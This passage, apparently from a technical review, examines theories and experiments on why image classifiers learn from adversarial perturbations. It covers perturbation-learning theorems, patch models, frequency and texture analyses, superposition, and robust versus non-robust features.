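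The theorem also assumes that the contributions to $\langle w, z\rangle$ do not largely cancel, which means that a new input $z$ must mostly align with the training examples of one class. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because the perturbation term would lose its advantage if the inner products between $z$ and the training inputs had random signs.

Fixed targets are harder to explain. With two classes they mean flipping every label, so that $t_n = -y_n$, and the mislabeled inputs then push directly against $w$. We can work out the result when the inputs are exactly perpendicular and all the coefficients are equal. The two terms add up to a positive multiple of

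$$\Big(\epsilon - \sqrt{d/N}\Big)\,\langle w, z\rangle.$$

At length $\sqrt{d/N}$, the attack also starts to fool the first network on its own training inputs. So with flipped labels, the second network recovers the original boundary only if the attack fools the first network, and otherwise it learns the reverse. The theorem does not cover perturbations this long. All the perturbations lie along $w$, so they add as much as $\epsilon^2$ to the inner products between attacked inputs, and keeping those inputs nearly perpendicular requires $\epsilon$ to be below about $0.58\sqrt{d/N}$. Kumano and colleagues treat flipped labels separately and also assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

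There is no such threshold with random targets. An attack only 1% as large as $\sqrt{d/N}$ is far too weak to fool the first network, but it is still enough once there are many more than 10,000 training examples. The second network can then learn a feature that no allowed perturbation could erase, because the attack's slight shift along that feature is the only thing in the data that predicts the labels. Success with random targets therefore does not show that a feature is non-robust. Fixed targets give much better evidence, since the attack has to overcome the features already in the image.

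### Perturbations on pure noise

Kumano and colleagues also consider perturbations placed on $N'$ random noise inputs instead of training images. The mislabeled-input term is now an average of $N'$ unrelated values of about $\sqrt d$ each, or roughly $\sqrt{d/N'}$. For inputs on which the first network has a clear margin, the perturbation term is at least about $d/\sqrt{N'N}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/N}$. The theorem no longer needs the assumption that contributions do not cancel. If $d > N'^2$, $N' \ge N$ and both $d$ and $N'$ are large, the two networks agree on any given input with probability at least 99.99%. The second network also classifies the first network's training set correctly, although it was not trained on any of it.

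In the simulation of this result, the original training set consisted of random vectors with random labels, so it had no class features and the first network could only memorize it. After training on 10,000 perturbed noise inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the second network still classified 99% of the original training set correctly, compared with 50% when the noise had no perturbations. Perturbations thus contain whatever the first network has learned, including memorized data, and only accuracy on new data can show that it learned a feature. The simulation also worked far outside the theorem's conditions, which would require more than 100 million dimensions for this many noise inputs.

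On real images, Kumano and colleagues used a six-layer convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. These are the test accuracies for $\ell_2$ perturbations:

| Data | Images, random targets | Images, fixed targets | Noise, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

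Noise is the easier case in the theory, but in practice it was much harder than images with random targets, and on CIFAR-10 the second network did no better than guessing. The paper suggests that features a network extracts from noise may not carry over to natural images. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels did work on CIFAR-10 images, giving 54.9% accuracy for random targets and 16.8% for fixed ones.

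### Wide networks and any data

A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the requirement that inputs be nearly perpendicular. Its result holds for any data distribution, any training time and perturbations of any length from an ordinary one-step gradient attack. The network may use plain ReLU and biases, but it must be very wide. In the simplest case, where the loss is minus the margin, the width $m$ must exceed $d^2(T_1+T_2)^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the training times of the two networks. For MNIST and a total training time of 1, that is about 600,000 neurons.

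This condition puts the networks in the lazy regime, as the authors say themselves, because a neuron's response to an input changes by at most about $dT_1/\sqrt m$ during training. Apart from a random part left over from initialization, the first network's output is close to

$$\frac{T_1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N y_n\,\Phi(x_n, z)\,\langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where, for plain ReLU, $\Phi(x_n, z)$ is the share of random neurons that are active on both $x_n$ and $z$. The perturbation of $x_n$ again points along a weighted sum of the training inputs, but now the inputs most similar to $x_n$ count for more. It also has a random part that comes from the initial weights. The sum can grow in proportion to $T_1\sqrt d$ while the random part stays roughly constant, so longer training and higher dimension both make the perturbation more informative.

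The main theorem gives three conditions under which the two networks agree on an input $z$ when the targets are random. The first network's approximate output must be large enough to outweigh its random part. The same must hold for a similar formula describing the second network, whose error also includes what is left of the mislabeled inputs after averaging. Finally, the two formulas must have the same sign, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kumano and colleagues therefore derive a condition that is easier to interpret. It weights each training example by the size of its inner product with $z$. For plain ReLU, the share of the total weight that favors one class must exceed a threshold, which lies between 67% and 100% depending on the data. The threshold is lower for a leaky ReLU with a larger $\gamma$.

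Experiments tested the theorem on two Gaussian classes with means of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$ in every coordinate. The second network trained on the perturbations alone. At 100 dimensions, their length was 0.01, about a thousandth of the length of an input. The second network matched the first more closely as the dimension grew, and the match was more stable at larger widths. About 100 neurons were enough, whereas the theorem would require 10,000 at 100 dimensions even for a total training time of 1.

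Perturbation learning therefore does not require hidden weights to become aligned with features. In both papers, the "class features" are sums of raw training inputs. The authors acknowledge that deep networks probably use higher-level features and that attackers probably exploit them.

### The same experiment in the patch model

In the patch model of Li and Li (2024), strong and weak features compete directly, so we can ask which the second network learns. We derive the answer below from their growth law, but Li and Li do not prove it.

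The first network relies on the weak feature $v$, so the attack replaces $\beta v_y$ with $\epsilon v_t$ in the weak patches, where $t$ is the target class. The strong patches still contain $u_y$, the robust feature of the original class.

With random targets, $u_y$ appears equally often with every label, so its contributions to each filter's updates cancel on average. Only $v_t$ predicts the label, so the second network learns $v$.

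With fixed targets, both features predict the label perfectly, so the growth coefficients determine which one the network learns. With the numbers from Li and Li's simulation, the strong patch contributes $2^3 = 8$, as in ordinary training. The fifteen weak patches now have strength 1.2 instead of 1, so they contribute $15 \times 1.2^3 \approx 26$ instead of 15. This increases the weak feature's lead. If both features start equal, the strong feature has grown by a factor of only 1.4 when $v$ takes off, compared with 2.1 in ordinary training. The second network again learns $v$ and classifies clean inputs correctly, because their weak patches contain $v_y$.

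The patch model thus predicts nearly perfect accuracy with both kinds of target, while real networks reach about 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 with random targets and about 20% to 45% with fixed ones. This gap suggests that image networks also learn a good deal from the visible content. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured this directly by training a ResNet-18 on fixed-target images. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the network assigned 33.2% of clean test images to their true class and 27.3% to the next class on the list, which is the label it had learned to associate with the visible content. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. These networks clearly used both features, whereas the patch model relies almost completely on one.

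Perturbation learning is consistent with both the patch model and the averaging account, in which standard training adds up robust cluster centers. If the second network also averages, the calculation for flipped labels applies to cluster data, with the number of clusters in place of $N$. Training with fixed targets then works once the attack is strong enough to fool the first network, even though the data contain no separate weak feature.

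### Perturbations that carry no feature

Some adversarial examples can't teach a network anything. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starts. At each step, the attack lowers the first network's loss on the target class and the other ten networks' average loss on the true class. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

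When he used these perturbations in the fixed-target experiment, the second network's accuracy on true labels was 2.5%. It assigned 75.9% of test images to the next class on the list, so it had learned almost entirely from the visible content. Crawford and colleagues found the same in their replication. With non-transferable perturbations, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% for random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% for fixed ones.

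In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that their claim is that useful non-robust features exist, so removing a network's other flaws would not be enough to make it robust. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that fail to transfer are also the ones from which networks learn nothing.

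The two theorems differ on whether a perturbation can fool one network without carrying a feature. With nearly perpendicular data, networks trained on the same examples have similar boundaries, so an attack is unlikely to fool only one of them. In wide networks, part of the slope comes from the random initial weights and is unrelated to the classes. An attack that used only that part would fool one network without carrying a feature, and Nakkiran's attack may find roughly this kind of perturbation.

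The frequency of these examples depends on the radius. Crawford and colleagues compared the outputs of four other networks before and after each successful attack. At a radius of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network barely changed those outputs. At the usual radius of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so standard attacks at that radius nearly always change something that other networks also use.

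Nakkiran also gives an example of vulnerability in data without non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand perturbations of 0.9, but a ResNet-18 that fits 99.9% of 10,000 training images fails at 0.01. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. As in Hao and Zhang's regression, fitting wrong labels through short noise vectors makes the model fragile.

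### Leaked features and borrowed labels

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attack adds robust features of the target class to the images. He trained a linear model using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. When trained on the random-target images, the model reached 23.5% test accuracy, so robust features can explain a good part of the 63.3% that networks trained on those images reach on CIFAR-10. The 23.5% is a lower bound on what robust features can contribute, because he tested only linear ones. When trained on the fixed-target images, the model reached 6.8%, which is below chance.

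Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is why they included fixed targets. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature is initially unrelated to the labels, so the shift creates a small correlation that a network can learn. With fixed targets, every cat image labeled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so a network that relies on the feature would learn to label cats as dogs. The formula for nearly perpendicular data also shows that a weak attack is enough for random targets but not for flipped ones.

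Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on mislabeled images without adversarial perturbations. He first trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace also used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those labeled pictures classified digits with 91% accuracy. He concludes that training on mislabeled adversarial examples is a form of distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network learned.

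Engstrom and colleagues agree that the second network inherits the first one's features, but argue that this could not produce accuracy on the test set unless the features were useful. Training on labels from a trained network is also not enough to produce that accuracy. In Nakkiran's dataset, every label matches the first network's prediction for the perturbed image, but the second network still learns nothing about the true classes.

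### Doubts about how far the results extend

Another objection is that the features may be useful only for the kind of training that produced them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested non-robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without class labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. The features were far less useful there than robust or natural ones, and the paper calls them shortcuts specific to one type of training. This does not undermine the two theorems, in which the labels determine the direction of every perturbation. It is harder to reconcile with the patch model, where the weak feature recurs in most patches of an image and so ought to be useful to a network that fills in hidden patches.

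They also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features are mostly not robust under AutoAttack, and suggest that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness. These features come from another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on the altered images gave 21.9% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 0% for standard training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training.

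Crawford and colleagues explain this shortfall differently. In their replication at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network but only 2.0% for a network trained normally on its "robust" images. More than 90% of the successful attacks on the second network clearly changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust images still contain non-robust features, which standard training then learns. This explanation answers the point about robustness, but not the finding that non-robust features are of little use in self-supervised learning.

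There is also a warning from theory about relying on linear models. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied adversarial training, not perturbation learning, but at such a large radius that the attacked examples are in effect mislabeled. The two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $\mu > 0$, and a positive weight $\theta$ gives the best possible classifier. With a linear loss and step size $\eta$, the average update is

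$$\theta \to \theta + \eta(\mu - \epsilon) \ \text{ if } \theta > 0, \qquad \theta \to \theta + \eta(\mu + \epsilon) \ \text{ if } \theta < 0.$$

When $\epsilon$ exceeds $\mu$, the weight keeps crossing zero. Its upward steps are longer than its downward ones, so it spends more time above zero than below. The share of time it is positive is $(\epsilon+\mu)/(2\epsilon)$. With $\mu = 1$, that is five-sixths at $\epsilon = 1.5$ and still 52.5% at $\epsilon = 20$. In Hayes's simulation at $\epsilon = 20$, the classifier reached 84.06% clean accuracy, compared with a best possible 84.13%. A run that stopped on a negative weight would have reached only about 16%.

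Hayes found no such effect in nonlinear networks trained on CIFAR-10, and he urges caution in drawing conclusions about images from this setting. The same caution applies to Kumano and colleagues' first theorem because it depends on a linear boundary. With such a boundary, one perturbation direction works for every input, including pure noise, but on CIFAR-10 the second network learned nothing from perturbed noise.

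## Whether real images contain the features the models assume

Li and Li (2024) compare their strong patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and their weak patches to the animals' texture blended into a random background. The proofs do not depend on this comparison, but they describe real images only if each class has a few strong features and many weak ones, the two kinds point in unrelated directions, and standard training learns the weak ones first. Perturbation learning suggests that useful weak features exist, but the evidence for the other conditions is mixed.

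### Images rebuilt from a network's responses

Nobody can read the features off a photograph, so Li and Li worked backward from trained networks. Let $G(X)$ be the output of a network's last hidden layer for an image $X$. For each image, they searched for a new image $\hat X$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \|G(\hat X) - G(X)\|_2 .$$

Li and Li treat $\hat X$ as the non-robust version of the image if $G$ comes from a standard network, and as the robust version if $G$ comes from an adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar method. Li and Li then ran standard and adversarial training and tracked accuracy on both versions. They used a ResNet-18 for MNIST at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3, and a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) at radius 8/255.

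On all three datasets, standard training mainly learned to classify the non-robust versions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust versions and limited it on the non-robust ones. Both results agree with the theorems, although Li and Li do not report seeing the two phases from their simulation in these experiments.

However, the experiment is partly circular. The non-robust images contain whatever a standard network responds to, and networks trained the same way from different random starts tend to have similar decision boundaries, so a second standard network should do well on these images whatever they contain. The search may also leave its starting image looking almost the same, because small changes to an unrelated image can be enough to match the target's response in a standard network's last hidden layer. The result is then in effect an adversarial example, and an adversarially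 trained network that misses the target class may only be resisting an attack made for another network.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) give numbers for a similar experiment. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from several ResNet-50 networks, one standard and the others adversarially trained at different $\ell_2$ radii. The table shows the accuracy of two networks on these images.

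| Network tested | Original images | Rebuilt from standard network | Rebuilt, radius 1/4 | Rebuilt, radius 1/2 | Rebuilt, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarially trained, radius 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |

The second row shows the circularity, since the adversarially trained network does best on images rebuilt from a network trained with the same radius. It is as accurate on those images as on the originals, probably because they were rebuilt from that very network.

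The first row fits the averaging account better than the patch model, which predicts that a standard network will do badly on images that contain only robust features. The real network correctly classified 69.2% of the radius-1/2 images, a higher percentage than for images rebuilt from a standard network.

But the rebuilt images may not be free of weak features. Crawford and colleagues trained a network normally on robust images and then rebuilt the images a second time from that network. The new images resembled the search's starting images rather than the target classes, as they do with a standard network. They conclude that a dataset alone does not determine which features a network will use, because features also depend on how the network processes the images. If so, no set of rebuilt images can cleanly measure how much of each kind of feature a network has learned.

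### Spatial frequency

A definition of non-robust features that does not refer to a trained network would avoid the circularity. The most popular candidate is high spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave:

$$\mathcal F(k,l) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(km/M + ln/N)},$$

where $x(m,n)$ is the value of one pixel in an image of $M \times N$ pixels. The wave $(k,l)$ completes $k$ cycles along one side of the image and $l$ along the other. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, one cycle is a slow change from dark to light and back, while 16 cycles alternate from each pixel to the next. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

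Wang and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, hypothesized that convolutional networks exploit high frequencies and that this makes them less robust. Early defenses that blurred or compressed images seemed to support this. But *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) had already found that adversarial perturbations for a standard network spread evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies. Removing high frequencies from the input did not make a network robust.

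The answer also depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) restricted PGD to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against a standard ResNet-18, and low-frequency attacks against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum without reversing this pattern.

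In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images after removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of the evidence on robust overfitting, thus seems unusual in how little its classes depend on low frequencies.

Later work found that these differences, which Maiya and colleagues attributed to the dataset alone, also depend on the network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from adversarial examples and then gradually restored them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks first rose to about 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the attack's high frequencies returned. At low frequencies, these networks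 had nearly the same accuracy on attacked and clean images, while vision transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points.

Studies from 2026 also find no single vulnerable frequency band. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, a standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 network did. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacks of radius 8/255 on models that take both images and text succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high frequencies.

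In the patch model, non-robust features only have to be weak compared with the perturbation radius, and they can have any frequency. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can erase a pattern that shifts color values by 5/255, whether it is a broad gradient or a fine grain. Fine detail in photographs tends to be fainter than broad shading, so high-frequency features will often be non-robust.

This also helps make sense of a recent argument for the high-frequency view. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) links the vulnerability shared by different classifiers to an image's high-frequency content, and proposes sharpening images before any attack to protect them. In the patch model, sharpening would strengthen a weak feature, so an attack of the same radius could no longer erase all of it.

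### Texture and shape

Li and Li's comparison of weak patches to texture recalls a well-known 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) raised the question of whether adversarial training changes this preference. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that it shifts networks toward shape, although their hidden neurons have no strong preference for either and mostly detect simple, low-level features. These results seemed to match the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely on ears and noses instead of texture.

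Newer tests cast doubt on both parts of this account. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the mixed images favor texture in any network that sums evidence over positions, because the texture covers the whole picture, including the background. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of a standard ResNet-50's original accuracy remained.

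| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 80% | Texture |
| Cutting into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces | 83% | Overall shape |
| Cutting into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces | 28% | Shape of parts |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. In the last test, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The result for texture is weaker than it looks because, by their own measure, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture.

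The shuffling tests are also relevant to the patch model, because the network in the theorems adds up its responses to the patches without regard to their order, so shuffling whole patches would not change its output. A ResNet-50 behaves roughly this way when the shuffled pieces are about 75 pixels wide, but not when they are about 37 pixels wide. If the patch model describes such a network, the patches must be fairly large parts of an object, not small squares of fur.

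Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested the effect of adversarial training in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The older test reports only the share of shape answers among all correct answers, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. An increase in the score may only mean that the network has become worse at recognizing textures. Kim and colleagues built separate images for the two cues, from ten classes with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, and measured how highly a network ranks the correct label for each.

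Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with a baseline. The older test showed a clear shift toward shape ($p = 0.00005$), but the new one showed no significant shift ($p = 0.489$). The networks also did not become more sensitive to either cue. This is good reason to doubt the older finding, but it does not prove that adversarial training has no effect on the preference for shape. Kim and colleagues expected no effect and count its absence as evidence that their test works, so the result is not also independent evidence that there is no effect.

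Texture is therefore a poor proxy for the weak feature. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but their contrast is far too high for an attacker to erase them with a perturbation of 8/255, while the outline of a gray cat on a gray sofa may be faint enough to erase.

### Which features a network learns first

In the patch model, networks learn the weak feature first under both standard and adversarial training. If real networks did the same, a network given standard training would depend on non-robust features as soon as it learned anything.

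Wang and Horne (2020), by contrast, used PGD attacks to find a stage of standard training at which networks start to rely heavily on non-robust features to improve their clean accuracy (*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*). This implies that the networks relied on non-robust features less earlier in training, and so learned at least some robust features first.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur. The study compared a ResNet-18's responses to clean and damaged images throughout standard training. In the layers closest to the input, the responses were most alike early on and then became less similar. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, freezing these layers early in training raised accuracy on damaged images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them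 to an earlier state later in training raised it to 43.1%. Random damage is much easier to withstand than an attack, so this is only indirect evidence about non-robust features.

A modified patch model could produce the observed order. Suppose most images have a strong feature with the larger growth coefficient, as in Li and Li's simulation with the strong patch raised from 2 to 3, and the rest have only weak features. Standard training would learn the strong feature first. Once it had fitted most of the images, the rest would still have large gradients, which would push the filters toward the weak features. The final network would use both, which would also be consistent with the 69.2% accuracy on images rebuilt from a robust network. However, Li and Li's density condition rules out such data.

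### Whether weak and strong features are separate

Li and Li assume that all features are perpendicular, so a filter that has learned only the weak feature does not respond to the strong one. Springer and colleagues propose that many weak features are instead small pieces of strong ones, like the whiskers in a cat's face. They call these features entangled, and contrast them with weak patterns unrelated to anything a person would recognize.

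To test this, they trained a network on mislabeled adversarial examples, so that it would learn mostly non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at chance. On CIFAR-10 images rebuilt at radii from 1/4 to 1, where chance is 10%, accuracy was 21% to 23% with random targets. It was still 13% to 14% with fixed targets, even though any robust features the network had learned would then point to the wrong class. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, where chance is 11%, accuracy was 25% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with fixed ones.

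These margins are small on CIFAR-10 and may have an explanation other than entanglement. Crawford and colleagues argue that images rebuilt from a robust network still contain separate weak features. If so, a network that has learned only weak features could classify some of those images correctly.

Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made against a robust network fool other networks more often than examples made against a standard one. This result is harder to reconcile with perpendicular features. In the patch model, an attack on a robust network changes the strong features. A standard network barely responds to those features, so the attack should hardly transfer. If the strong and weak features overlap, the same perturbation can change both kinds.

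If weak and strong features were entangled, a filter that had learned the weak one would already respond to the strong one. Adversarial training could then refine that filter instead of learning a new one in a different direction. This is closer to *Feature Purification* than to Li and Li's model.

### Features that share directions inside the network

Even if features are separate in the images, superposition can make them overlap inside a network that has more features than dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

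Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

If features $i$ and $j$ have directions $W_i$ and $W_j$ in the hidden layer, activating feature $i$ also changes the reconstruction of feature $j$, in proportion to $\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$. The negative biases in $b$ suppress small errors of this kind. An attacker can overcome the biases by activating many overlapping features slightly, so that the errors add up.

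We can estimate the effect by hand. If all 100 directions have length 1 and spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, then $WW^\top = 5I$. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, a perturbation of a given length can change one reconstructed feature by up to

$$\|W^\top W_j\| = \sqrt{W_j^\top W W^\top W_j} = \sqrt5 \approx 2.2$$

times as much as it could if each feature had its own dimension. As in the averaging account, the attacker gains by pushing a little in many directions at once.

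Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature is active, since a network can pack rarely active features more tightly. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. So in this toy model, changing either one changes the other.

The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

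*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same toy network to test which features adversarial training removes. Its data contained 30 robust features with amplitude 6 and 70 non-robust features with amplitude 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept all 30 robust ones. Standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels, so the attack must have caused the network to drop the non-robust features there.

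This agrees with the end result of adversarial training in Li and Li's model, but the settings make a clean separation likely. The attack's length is 10% of the average input's. At the highest sparsity, a typical input has about three active robust features with values near 5.7, so its length is about 10 and the attack's is about 1, five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. Dropping an active non-robust feature also adds only about 1/900 as much reconstruction loss as dropping an active robust one. An experiment with amplitudes between 0.2 and 6 would show whether the network drops features at the point where the attack can erase them. In addition, the toy network only reconstructs its input, so no feature predicts a class.

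Superposition and the patch model are separate explanations of why networks are easy to attack. Li and Li assume enough dimensions for all features to be perpendicular, which rules out superposition among them, but their network is still easy to attack after standard training. Gorton and Lewis's toy network becomes vulnerable even though all its features are equally strong. Real networks could have both problems.

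### Attacks that use no shared feature

Attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 nearly always change something that other networks also use, but this is less true of attacks on adversarially trained networks. At the same radius, 37% of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network barely changed the average output of four others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks adversarial bugs. Their share fell to 3.5% at 32/255. A good part of an adversarially trained network's remaining vulnerability at 8/255 is therefore specific to that network, and the patch model has no clear counterpart for it.

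Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes the features a network shares with others trained like it. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about 3/255 for standard networks and 13/255 for adversarially trained ones. This measurement doesn't use rebuilt images, and it supports Li and Li's main claim that adversarial training leads networks to use stronger features. Sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs the weights during training instead of the inputs, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28% but left the average smallest perturbation at about 3/255. A network can therefore lose many of its bugs without learning stronger features.

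However, the four comparison networks learned from the same training images as the network under attack. If all five networks memorized the same examples, an attack that copies noise from one of those examples into a new image would change the comparison networks' outputs too, and the test would count the attack as using a feature of the data. Training the comparison networks on different images from the same classes would separate the two cases, because only attacks that use features shared by a class would still transfer.
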